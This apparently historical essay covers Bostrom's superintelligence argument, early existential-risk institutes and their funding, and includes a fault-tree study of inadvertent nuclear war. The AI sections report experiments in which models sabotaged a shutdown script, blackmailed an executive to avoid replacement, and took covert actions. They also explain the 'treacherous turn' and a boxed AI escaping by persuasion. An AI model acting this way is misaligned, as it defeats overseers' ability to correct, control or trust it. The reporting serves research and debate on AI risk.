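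A better objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Developers train their systems on human writing and reward helpful behaviour, so decent goals may be much more likely than a goal like making paperclips. Bostrom has to reply that decent goals are still not guaranteed, and that the thesis only rules out relying on intelligence alone to produce them. This is right, but it means his argument depends mostly on his later premises.

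A 2025 experiment supports both sides. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and declared that AI should enslave humanity. A small amount of training had changed its apparent aims without making it stupid, as one would expect from the thesis. Yet the kinds of bad behaviour that appeared together were ones that recognisably go together in people, which suggests that what a model learns from people does constrain the goals it is likely to have.

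### Shared instrumental goals

Some intermediate aims are usually useful whatever a machine's final goal is. MIRI's agenda made this point about acquiring resources, and Bostrom also lists staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent and improving its technology. Keeping its present goals is the least obvious of these. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it will make fewer if somebody changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

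The list applies only to a system that pursues goals over time. Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011, came to doubt that people needed to build such a system. In a 2019 report he described an economy of many specialised AI services, each doing a limited task. Sandberg says Drexler thought this was closer to what engineers and companies were likely to want. His proposal is a stronger version of Karnofsky's "tool AI", because it does not depend on one machine answering every question. The objection is that companies also want systems that can finish long projects without supervision, which requires them to keep pursuing a goal and overcome obstacles. A group of services that together run a business might also behave like an agent.

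Some tests from 2025 found behaviour of the kind Bostrom predicted. Palisade Research, an American safety group, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer was about to shut down. The model often altered the shutdown script so that it could continue, but did so much less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic gave models from several companies control of email at an imaginary firm, and many of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The testers designed both situations to bring out such behaviour. The results do not clearly show whether the models were protecting their ability to finish a task, as the premise implies, or imitating the many stories in which machines do this.

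### A fast takeoff

The third premise is that a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to respond. Bostrom treats the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard each further improvement is. While people do all the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the work, the effort grows with the machine's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or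 years, and slow if it takes decades or longer.

The answer therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which cannot be worked out from the formula. Robin Hanson, an economist associated with FHI, argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations across a whole economy, so no single project would pull far ahead. Research also needs experiments and computer chips, which take time however clever the researcher is. Bostrom replied that if the missing piece were software, the right program could immediately run on all the computers then available and read everything on the internet.

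Even a moderate takeoff could reward teams that rush. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first circulated a model in 2013 in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The danger tends to rise with the number of teams. More surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know how far along their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly what it would gain by neglecting safety.

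By 2026 AI companies were using AI in their own research, and the premise had moved from philosophy into the mainstream of the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as co-authors, along with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a forecast from that November, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027.

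Others were less confident about the AI systems of mid-2026. Before running the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would produce a paper that the original researchers would rate favourably. Seven put it at 30 per cent or less. Seven also expected that any failure would come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one named execution. These are only the expectations of a small group, but if judgement does stay hard to automate, people will remain the bottleneck and the takeoff will be slower.

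### The difficulty of control

Bostrom divides the methods of control into two kinds. One limits what the machine can do, for instance by confining it to a sealed computer that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied this arrangement in 2012. But somebody has to read the answers, and a superintelligence might persuade that person to let it out. Confining the machine so strictly that it could influence nobody would make it useless.

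The other kind of method gives the machine goals that make it safe to leave unrestricted. Writing these goals down directly is hard because a machine may satisfy the wording in a way nobody wanted. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Bostrom preferred an indirect approach, in which the machine works out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and acts on that. Programmers then don't have to list every human value, but they must still define "wiser" and give the machine the goal of acting on the answer.

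Bostrom argues that even if AI develops gradually, developers cannot rely on the usual engineering method of building weak versions, watching them fail and improving the next ones. A machine with bad goals that is still too weak to resist its makers has every reason to behave well, since they would correct it or switch it off if it behaved badly. It would pass its tests, earn more freedom and change course only when nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Good test results would therefore not distinguish such a machine from a safe one.

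The answer is powerful, but it assumes that a machine becomes good at deception before its makers catch it deceiving badly. So far researchers have caught a good deal. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, in about 13 per cent of tests. Special training reduced this to 0.4 per cent. That is how trial and error is supposed to work, but the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. They could not say how much of the improvement would remain without it.

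## Four organisations founded between 2011 and 2014: GCRI, CSER, the Global Challenges Foundation and FLI

FHI's success encouraged others. When Ó hÉigeartaigh listed its achievements for Beckstead in April 2014, he included CSER at Cambridge and FLI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), two similar new centres that FHI's members and associates had advised and supported. GCRI and the Global Challenges Foundation were also only a few years old. The founders of GCRI thought the field needed professional risk analysis, those of CSER academic respectability, those of the Global Challenges Foundation better international decision-making, and those of FLI a wider audience.

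### GCRI: risk analysts without a central office

Risk analysts estimate how often reactors, dams or food supplies fail and which precautions are worth their cost. In 2010, Baum was working in geography at Pennsylvania State University, and Barrett had studied engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. They met that year at the annual American conference for risk analysts, where Baum was co-chairing two sessions on global catastrophic risk. According to GCRI's early blog, both wanted to make a career of the subject, so they compared the existing organisations and decided that another was needed.

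They found colleagues in much the same way. Baum had met the legal scholar Arden Rowell at the 2008 conference, and Jianhua Xu, a risk researcher in Beijing, approached him after a session in Sydney in 2012. Because members stayed where they lived, GCRI could draw on many specialists cheaply. In November 2012 it hosted a discussion of nuclear winter with scholars from Stanford, Bristol, Johns Hopkins and the US Air Force's Air War College. But few people had much time to work on the institute itself. Grant Wilson, a recent law graduate, wrote to Baum for career advice in June 2012. Baum recalled in *Meet The Team Tuesdays* that within months Wilson was central to much of GCRI's work and was leading several attempts to raise money. One was a crowdfunding appeal to pay for a single research paper.

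### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

GCRI's most technical early study, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), estimated how likely the United States and Russia were to fight a nuclear war because one of them wrongly believed it was under attack. It excluded deliberate first strikes and weapons that go off without orders. The study used a fault tree, a method engineers use to assess the safety of nuclear power stations. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it, marking where several must happen together (AND) and where any one is enough (OR).

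The tree follows the American warning procedure:

1. One type of sensor, such as a satellite that detects hot gas from rockets, registers a possible launch. Officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate, and nearly all alarms end there.
2. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, seems to confirm the launch, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
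4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a response.

If the missiles seemed to come from a submarine near the coast, leaders would have almost no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian procedure was roughly the same.

A political crisis makes the procedure more dangerous. The American system gave intelligence about the other side's intentions about as much weight as satellites or radar. In a crisis, therefore, an alarm from one type of sensor might be enough if nobody could explain it in time. This gives the tree two main branches, which an OR connects:

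- In calm periods, a false alarm must reach the second step AND officers must promote it to the third AND a leader must decide to launch.
- In a crisis, a leader must decide to launch AND either officers must have promoted a two-sensor alarm OR a one-sensor alarm must have remained unexplained until time ran out.

A nuclear explosion set off by terrorists can enter either branch as another possible cause of a false alarm.

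To calculate a probability from the tree, Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as independent events that occur randomly at a constant average rate. They multiplied probabilities at each AND and added rates at each OR. If, for example, two false alarms a year reach the second step, officers promote one in 100 of them, and leaders launch in one in ten of those cases, the expected number of wars is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year. For a rate x, the chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is close to x when x is small.

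The crisis branch also depends on the chance that a one-sensor alarm is still unexplained when leaders run out of time. In the model, this chance is e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes officers take to explain an alarm and w is the number of minutes leaders have. The chance is less than 1 per cent when leaders have five times the average, about 14 per cent when they have twice the average, and 100 per cent when they have no time.

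The main inputs show how little evidence there was:

| Input | Values in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-sensor alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Two-sensor alarms | None in four years out of seven, two in the others | The same figures |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One clear case in 50 years, over Cuba in 1962 |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
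| Chance that a leader launches after a serious false alarm | Anywhere from 0 to 1, with low values likelier | No launches, and one known case of a leader considering it |

A computer picked a value for each input from its range, calculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times. The preprint of June 2013 gives these annual probabilities of war:

| Assumption | Median | Mean | Range containing 90% of results |
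|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range is 350 times the bottom under one assumption and 5,000 times under the other, mainly because there is almost no historical data on the last steps in the tree. The only serious false alarm of the highest kind that Barrett and colleagues knew of was in 1995, when Russian leaders considered whether a Norwegian research rocket was an American missile. If an event has not happened on any of the n occasions when it could have, their formula puts its average probability at 1/(n + 2). After a single occasion that is one in three, which reflects the shortage of cases more than how presidents behave. The time available to leaders and the number of two-sensor alarms also had large effects. The alarm figures were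 30 years old, because the American authorities had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The likelihood of nuclear terrorism was just as uncertain but mattered much less, because such attacks were far rarer in the model than ordinary false alarms.

Under this formula, halving the number of false alarms cuts the estimated risk by less than half. Fewer alarms mean fewer occasions on which officers declined to promote one, so the estimated chance of promotion rises.

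Barrett and colleagues compared the result with the 37 years without such a war since 1975, when the current procedures began. This record would be surprising if the annual risk were above 8 per cent, so it does not contradict their averages. At the top of their main range, 7 per cent a year, the chance of 37 peaceful years would be about 7 per cent, and at the bottom more than 99 per cent. The record therefore makes the lower figures more plausible but does not rule out the higher ones. Barrett and colleagues also suspected that their estimate of the chance of a crisis was too high, because it came mostly from the Cold War, but they had left out other ways a war might start. Baum told GiveWell that the width of the range showed the limits of even a detailed study of such a risk.

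The model was more useful for comparing precautions. If one country moved its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast, and the other believed it, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year. If both did so, it fell to 0.3 per cent. If both secretly took their forces off alert half the time, it fell to 0.5 per cent, but this largely followed from the model's assumption that a country could not launch by mistake while off alert. A summary on IEET's site warned that somebody should first study how such measures would affect the risk of deliberate war.

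With the inputs in the table, the two countries would be in a crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time, but crises account for about half of the average risk in the main case. The other half comes from calm periods, which many earlier analysts had ignored.

### The double catastrophe

GCRI's founders thought that researchers should also study how catastrophes affect each other. Their best example is the scenario in *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), which concerns a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. This might cost only several billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise by around 2 °C a decade, ten times the current rate, until they reached the level they would have been at without the spraying.

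No government would want to stop in those circumstances, so Baum and colleagues looked for something that could force it to:

1. Governments start spraying. Temperatures stay level, but greenhouse gases go on accumulating.
2. A pandemic or nuclear war kills much of the world's population and destroys the industry that the spraying depends on.
3. The particles fall out, and the warming they had held back arrives within a few decades.
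4. The survivors, mostly in isolated farming regions, run out of fuel and fertiliser. The climate changes so fast that they do not know what to plant, and they may not have the right seeds even if they do.

Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they thought the survivors might adapt and build a stronger civilisation. They presented the scenario as plausible, not likely.

A well-organised programme would fail less often but more disastrously. If one small country did the spraying, a local war or epidemic could interrupt it, but other countries could take over or phase it out gradually. Neither world war would have been enough to stop a programme run by a broad coalition. Only a much larger catastrophe could, and that would leave nobody able to help. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities might also cool the Earth sharply before it cleared and the rapid warming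 began.

They expressed the decision as a comparison of expected values:

EV(spraying) = [EV(S) + EV(A) + EV(D)] − [EV(R) + EV(C)]

The first bracket covers a world with spraying: it succeeds (S), it stops without another catastrophe (A), or both disasters happen (D). The second covers a world without spraying, with either ordinary climate change (R) or climate change plus the same pandemic or war (C). Each term is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. C matters because the pandemic or war would be terrible anyway, so only the extra harm counts against spraying. If only the very worst catastrophes count, the rule is simpler. As GCRI (2020) summarised it, society should spray if climate change alone is more likely than the double catastrophe to cause one.

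The rule is reasonable, but nobody could apply it with confidence because the risk of nuclear war is so uncertain. The nuclear study's main median of 0.9 per cent a year implies about a 60 per cent chance of at least one inadvertent war in a century of spraying, while the bottom of its range implies a 2 per cent chance. Not every such war would end the spraying, which adds to the uncertainty. The practical advice does not depend on these numbers. Cutting emissions reduces the warming that an interruption could release, and communities that can feed themselves would be better off after almost any catastrophe. Baum argued in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* that people could judge climate engineering only by studying it together with the other catastrophes. A climate scientist is unlikely to estimate the risk of nuclear war, so this was useful work for an organisation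 like GCRI.

### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

The first paper GCRI announced, Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a single binding treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson thought only bioengineering was an immediate danger. In 2011 scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets, and existing treaties did not cover such work adequately.

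Wilson wanted a global treaty because researchers could otherwise move to countries without rules. The American physicist Richard Seed had threatened to do his human cloning in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Countries might also neglect safety to get ahead of one another. Wilson preferred one treaty to three because the technologies were likely to merge and a broad treaty could cover dangers not yet discovered.

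Wilson did not think ordinary courts could do the job, and used the Large Hadron Collider as his example. Opponents had sued to stop the collider, but an American appeals court ruled that Walter Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, had no right to bring the case because the harm he feared was too speculative. Wilson objected that this test depends only on how likely the harm is and not on how large. A lawsuit over almost any improbable catastrophe would fail it, even one over the destruction of the Earth.

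His alternative was a strong form of the precautionary principle, which says governments should act against a serious danger before the science is settled. The 1992 climate convention contains a weak form, under which countries should not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The convention on trade in endangered species goes further and requires its members to act in a species' interest when they are uncertain. Wilson wanted a similar duty for technology. An expert body would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If there were, every member state would have to regulate or ban it, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before they could continue. If nobody could estimate the probability of harm, the experts would identify the worst case, and states would have to take any steps against it that cost little.

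Wilson used AI as his example of this last rule. States would have to require an approved failsafe in every superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons. He worried that such a system might contain errors or viruses, have goals that conflict with people's interests, or compete with people for scarce resources. He also expected some companies to ignore the principles of Friendly AI. Many of these ideas came from the Singularity Institute, although he did not know the institute well. He wrote in his draft that it trained graduate students and executives and developed AI. A reader called Luke, presumably Muehlhauser, corrected this on GCRI's website, and Wilson thanked him.

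The failsafe is the weakest part of the plan. An expert body cannot approve a device that does not exist, and two years later MIRI found no satisfactory design for a shutdown button, even in a simple mathematical model. The rule also covers only AI that controls weapons, whereas MIRI feared that a superintelligence might gain such control by itself. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a copy of a program is harder to find than a laboratory. Wilson was more convincing in arguing that competition would push developers to neglect safety, and that rules in one country would not prevent this.

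*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013), a follow-up article on IEET's site, considered who should run the treaty. The United Nations Environment Programme had experience with biosafety and nanotechnology, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, so Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best.

Baum also suggested that a quicker approach would be to persuade DARPA, the American military's research agency, to build safety into its robotics programmes. He told GiveWell that this would have a large effect because DARPA played such a large part in AI research. He thought there was a reasonable chance of persuading it, because the Department of Defense was used to preventing accidents, though it might prefer to work on less speculative dangers. The advice soon became outdated, since private companies went on to build the leading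 AI systems.

### CSER and the reputation of risk research

GCRI's founders already had colleagues who took catastrophic risk seriously, whereas at Cambridge many scientists did not. Price was about to move there as professor of philosophy in 2011 when he shared a taxi with Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, at a conference in Copenhagen. In a *New York Times* essay in January 2013, Price recalled Tallinn saying he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003.

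Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that, as the plan took shape in the spring of 2012, he told Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, because serious risks might be going unexamined as a result. They decided to use the standing of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to counter that reputation. If well-known scientists discussed a neglected danger, others could do so without harming their careers, and the field could find out which dangers deserved attention. CSER's advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

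Price later called the problem a "reputation trap". Respectable scientists avoid a subject because anyone who takes it seriously loses respect. Those who do work on it already have bad reputations, so nobody looks at their evidence, and the subject's reputation never improves. His medical example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Colleagues laughed at them for years before they won a Nobel Prize, and patients presumably waited longer for good treatment. If the neglected idea were a warning about a new kind of pandemic, millions of people could die because of the delay.

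His main example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy at around room temperature. In 2011 he and a physicist friend compared two unlikely announcements. A respected research team had apparently measured particles travelling faster than light, and an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. The friend found the team's result more believable because of its reputation. Price thought Rossi's claim was more believable because it contradicted no basic law of physics, and they bet a dinner on it. The faster-than-light result turned out to come from a loose optical connection, so the team's reputation had been a poor guide. Rossi's reactor has never come into general use, although Price wrote hopefully about it in 2015.

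The cold fusion case also shows the difficulty with Price's argument. Price is right that wrongly dismissing a warning can be far worse than wasting time on a false one. But there are a great many fringe claims, and he accepts that most are mistaken. A centre that lends its reputation to such subjects needs a way to choose among them, or it will damage its own reputation without improving theirs. Its founders could reply that choosing among them was one purpose of the research they hoped to fund.

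When Cambridge publicised the plan in November 2012, newspapers and broadcasters in many countries covered it, mostly as a story about killer robots. The BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied". The coverage gave the founders a large audience, but it also associated them with the kind of science fiction that kept cautious scientists away.

Their own statements about AI were more measured. Price compared humanity's possible position to that of gorillas, which are in danger because people have reshaped their surroundings. A machine more intelligent than people might harm humanity in the same way, without hostility. He thought it reasonable to expect such machines in this century or the next. The gorilla comparison illustrates the danger clearly but gives no reason to think it likely, and it adds little to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already written.

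Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that CSER's research programmes had not started. A large application to the European Research Council had narrowly failed, and the first priority was to raise money for research. The second was to recruit influential people, because CSER's leaders wanted it to have enough academic and political power to turn research into policy. Rees and Price had shown that eminent people would lend their names to the subject, but not yet that this would lead to research. All three founders had other full-time jobs, and Ó hÉigeartaigh still worked partly for FHI, though he was about to give CSER four days a week. The founders also advised policymakers and gave public lectures, and Rees was organising two workshops on emerging technologies for senior scientists and officials.

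### The Global Challenges Foundation and world governance

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who had made a fortune on the Swedish stock market, started the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. He had already published a short book about climate change, environmental damage, war and poverty, in which he argued that countries could not solve these problems separately. The foundation's *Our work* still attributes the biggest threats to countries' inability to deal with them effectively. The foundation therefore works to raise awareness of the risks and improve how countries make decisions together.

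Wilson wanted to add a treaty to the existing international system, while Szombatfalvy thought the system itself was inadequate. His diagnosis fits climate change well, because each country gains by leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others, but it fits AI less well. In 2014 the main obstacle to safe AGI was that nobody knew how to build it, and better international decision-making could at most have provided more time or funding for research. Better decision-making would have mattered more if several countries or companies had been racing to build AGI.

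The foundation had published little of its own by the end of 2014. Its main project was the report by Pamlin and Armstrong, which came out in February 2015 and included AI among 12 risks. Most of what the foundation said about AI at this stage therefore came from Armstrong, an FHI researcher. Szombatfalvy funded the report, which compared AI with the dangers that worried him more.

### FLI and the choice of outreach

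Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. They saw room for a group near Boston that could reach the scientists and students at MIT and Harvard. FHI and CSER were in England, and MIRI was on the other side of the United States and worked on the mathematics of AI.

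They held the launch at MIT on 24 May, as a public discussion of the benefits and risks of future technology. The actor Alan Alda, known for his interest in explaining science, chaired the panel. The speakers were Tallinn, the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek, and Andrew McAfee, who studied the economic effects of technology. According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), they discussed personal genetics, AI and how scientists could argue for safe technological progress.

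FLI's stated mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life", and to develop hopeful visions of the future. As this wording suggests, the founders meant mainly to bring researchers together and interest the public, rather than do the research themselves. This suited volunteers with other careers, since organising an event takes months rather than the years needed to staff a research programme. It also kept FLI from competing with FHI and MIRI for the few people who could do the technical work.

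CSER's founders had already encountered a weakness of outreach. Famous speakers can fill a hall, but good attendance does not show that anyone has changed their mind or heard anything more exact than a warning about robots. FLI also depended on largely the same people as the other groups. Tallinn had co-founded CSER and Church advised it, so FLI extended the field's reach but did not add an independent opinion of the risks.

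AI soon became FLI's main subject, although the mission statement does not mention it and the panel discussed it alongside genetics. Tegmark and Wilczek had already warned about superintelligent machines in an article written with Hawking and Russell that May. By the end of the year, FLI was preparing a private conference on the future of AI, to be held in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

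## How much money, staff and attention went to artificial intelligence in 2014

In 2014 FHI, MIRI and the newer institutes were together spending roughly $1.5 million a year on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of this was MIRI's budget. At least four of FHI's nine researchers worked on AI, and four ninths of its budget was about $0.5 million. CSER and FLI had hardly any money yet, and GCRI treated AI as one risk among several. By comparison, GiveWell had the impression that American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. It knew of no other catastrophic risk that got as much as $10 million a year from donors.

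### Budgets and staff

The figure for MIRI is the least certain part of this estimate. GiveWell took it from the tax form for 2012, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute and paid for the Singularity Summit and rationality training as well as research. Ratios in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the 2014 form, show that MIRI spent 84 per cent of its income that year. Its net assets were worth nearly two years' income. FLI was so new that its tax filings, listed in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, begin in 2014.

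| Organisation | Money | Staff | Main funders | Work on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | About £700,000 a year ($1.1 million) | 12, including 9 researchers | Oxford Martin School, industry, academic grants | At least 4 researchers | Beckstead, April 2014 |
| MIRI | About $1.1 million a year | A small team around Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein | Individual donors | Nearly everything | GiveWell, February 2014, for the budget |
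| CSER | £84,000 in starting money, and £50,000 a year promised for three years | One manager, shared with FHI | Jaan Tallinn and others | Research not yet begun | Beckstead, April 2014 |
| GCRI | No figure in GiveWell's overview | Mostly part-time members | – | One risk among several | GiveWell, February 2014 |
| FLI | First tax filing covers 2014 | Volunteers | – | One subject among several, soon the main one | ProPublica, for the filing |
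| Skoll Global Threats Fund | About $10 million in grants in 2011 | – | Jeff Skoll | None that GiveWell mentions | GiveWell, February 2014 |

The richest organisations, the Skoll fund and the Global Challenges Foundation, did the least on AI. Szombatfalvy started the foundation with about 500 million Swedish kronor, then worth around $70 million, but AI was only one of the 12 risks in its main project.

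FHI had only about £100,000 in reserve, enough for seven weeks, and it had recently used some of its savings to pay two researchers whose grants had run out before new ones began. A researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, rent and other essentials, or £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of the administration. Eighteen months earlier, FHI had advertised a post and found four people it wanted, but it could pay for only one. Hiring the other three would have cost about £230,000 a year, a third of its budget. Beckstead, in the questions he sent before the interview, suggested himself and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt as people FHI might have wanted but could not afford.

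### How grants steered FHI's research

More than 80 per cent of FHI's money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that. Such funders usually pay for a particular proposal, which the recipient must then work on. Shulman told GiveWell that FHI won grants reliably enough to survive, but that the grants often moved its work towards the funders' interests. The resulting projects were useful, but less useful than those FHI would have chosen, and applying repeatedly took time.

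The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, had agreed to fund research on population ethics at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The grant would pay for Toby Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time and a new researcher. Population ethics concerns how much it matters whether future people come to exist. Nick Bostrom's case for preventing extinction depends on the answer, so the grant was close to FHI's main concerns, but it did not pay Ord to study AI or nuclear war. FHI was also studying systemic risk with Amlin, an insurance company.

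According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, only Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Both worked on AI. Dewey could do so because a donation from the investor Alexander Tamas paid for his fellowship until the summer of 2015. The project that covered Bostrom's salary was due to end in August 2015, and FHI had not yet found replacement funding. AI therefore seems to have benefited from the institute's least restricted money, while researchers on other subjects had to satisfy outside funders.

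Unrestricted money would also have paid for small things that academic funders rarely support. FHI had given a few prizes, worth several thousand pounds in total, to students who outlined dissertations on subjects it cared about. It had once flown in a journalist, who then wrote about its work in *The Atlantic*. With about £600,000 more, Ó hÉigeartaigh would have hired managers and assistants so that Bostrom could spend less time in meetings, and moved some researchers off restrictive grants. With £3 million, he would have added a joint programme with CSER and detailed studies of synthetic biology, nuclear war and surveillance. He did not name AI in any of these plans, perhaps because he considered it better covered than the other dangers.

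Both witnesses were connected to FHI, and almost any research institute would rather have money without conditions. Neither named a project that FHI had abandoned because of a grant. Conditions are also useful because they require someone outside the institute to agree that the work is worth doing. The public saw little of this scrutiny in FHI's case. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but they had asked it not to keep the reports online.

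### Shared people and a division of work

CSER depended heavily on Tallinn and on FHI, with which it shared its only manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Tallinn had provided £60,000 to start it, and a further £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and raise his time at CSER from 30 to 80 per cent. The £50,000 a year it had been promised was £20,000 less than one postdoctoral researcher would cost. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one postdoc would be a poor test of the centre, and wanted at least two, plus a full-time coordinator. CSER was about to ask a large foundation for £1.5 million and expected an answer in November.

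Tallinn was also a founder of FLI and a donor to MIRI, so three of the five research institutes relied partly on his money or time. This made it easier for them to avoid duplicating each other's work, but it also made them vulnerable to changes in his opinions.

By 2014 MIRI had decided to concentrate on mathematics and leave FHI, CSER and FLI most of the outreach and most of the work on strategic questions, such as when AGI might arrive, who would build it and what governments should do. The division made sense because few people outside MIRI were working on problems like the Löbian obstacle, and ministers and journalists were more likely to listen to Oxford, Cambridge and MIT than to a small charity in Berkeley whose best-known writer had made his name on a blog. It also left a gap, because none of these organisations was running experiments on the neural networks that AI companies were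 then starting to use.

### The effective altruist organisations

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It began mainly with global poverty, but some of its members thought that people in the distant future mattered as much as people alive today, and this led them to existential risk. Several of its organisations were close to FHI and MIRI:

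- **GiveWell** ran a programme with Good Ventures to look for causes beyond its usual charities. In August 2014 they renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became a separate organisation.
- **The Centre for Effective Altruism** in Oxford housed Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It shared an office with FHI, and Beckstead was one of its trustees.
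- **The Global Priorities Project**, which Cotton-Barratt led, was a joint effort of the Centre and FHI. It studied how governments and donors should choose between causes.
- **AI Impacts**, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, collected evidence about when human-level AI might arrive and how quickly it might develop.
- **The Foundational Research Institute**, which Brian Tomasik and others founded in 2013, aimed to reduce suffering, including any that advanced AI might cause.

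The Foundational Research Institute disagreed with the other organisations about what mattered most. FHI usually considered the loss of a good future the worst outcome, while Tomasik worried more that humanity or its machines would survive and create suffering on an enormous scale, for instance in simulated minds. He thought making human survival more likely could do harm if the future contained enough suffering. Both groups still had reason to study how to control a superintelligence.

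GiveWell had by far the best prospects of bringing in new money, because it worked with Good Ventures, a foundation with a very large fortune. GiveWell had set a "stretch goal" of making substantial commitments to global catastrophic risks by the end of 2014. In February its published reviews covered seven dangers, including asteroids, volcanoes and antibiotic resistance, but not AI. Its review of AI was still forthcoming in June.

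GiveWell also found it hard to get independent advice, because most of the people it could find who compared different catastrophic risks had links to effective altruism, as GiveWell itself did. Their support for work on AI was worth considering, but it was weak evidence of what people outside the movement thought.

### How often other people mentioned AI

The best attempt to measure attention is in Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), the full version of their report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which they prepared during 2014. Seth Baum led the review of publications. He and his colleagues listed 178 relevant books and reports, then looked for publications that surveyed at least three global dangers. They found 40 and could obtain 22. They went through the whole of each of these 22, and of ten annual reports from the World Economic Forum, and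 recorded which of 34 dangers it mentioned. They counted the ten Forum reports as one entry and Bostrom only once, so there were at most 23 entries.

The survey of organisations started with 180 names and was narrowed to 19 organisations that worked on several dangers. It then recorded which dangers each organisation's website mentioned.

| Danger | Publications (at most 23) | Organisations (19) |
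|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 21 | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 18 | 13 |
| Pandemics | 17 | 12 |
| Nanotechnology | 13 | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence | 11 | 5 |

AI came up more often than Armstrong had expected. About half the publications and a quarter of the organisations mentioned it, but only 4 of the 131 one-line descriptions in GCRI's directory had mentioned it. The difference is partly due to method, since an organisation can include a minor interest on a web page but has no room for it in a single line.

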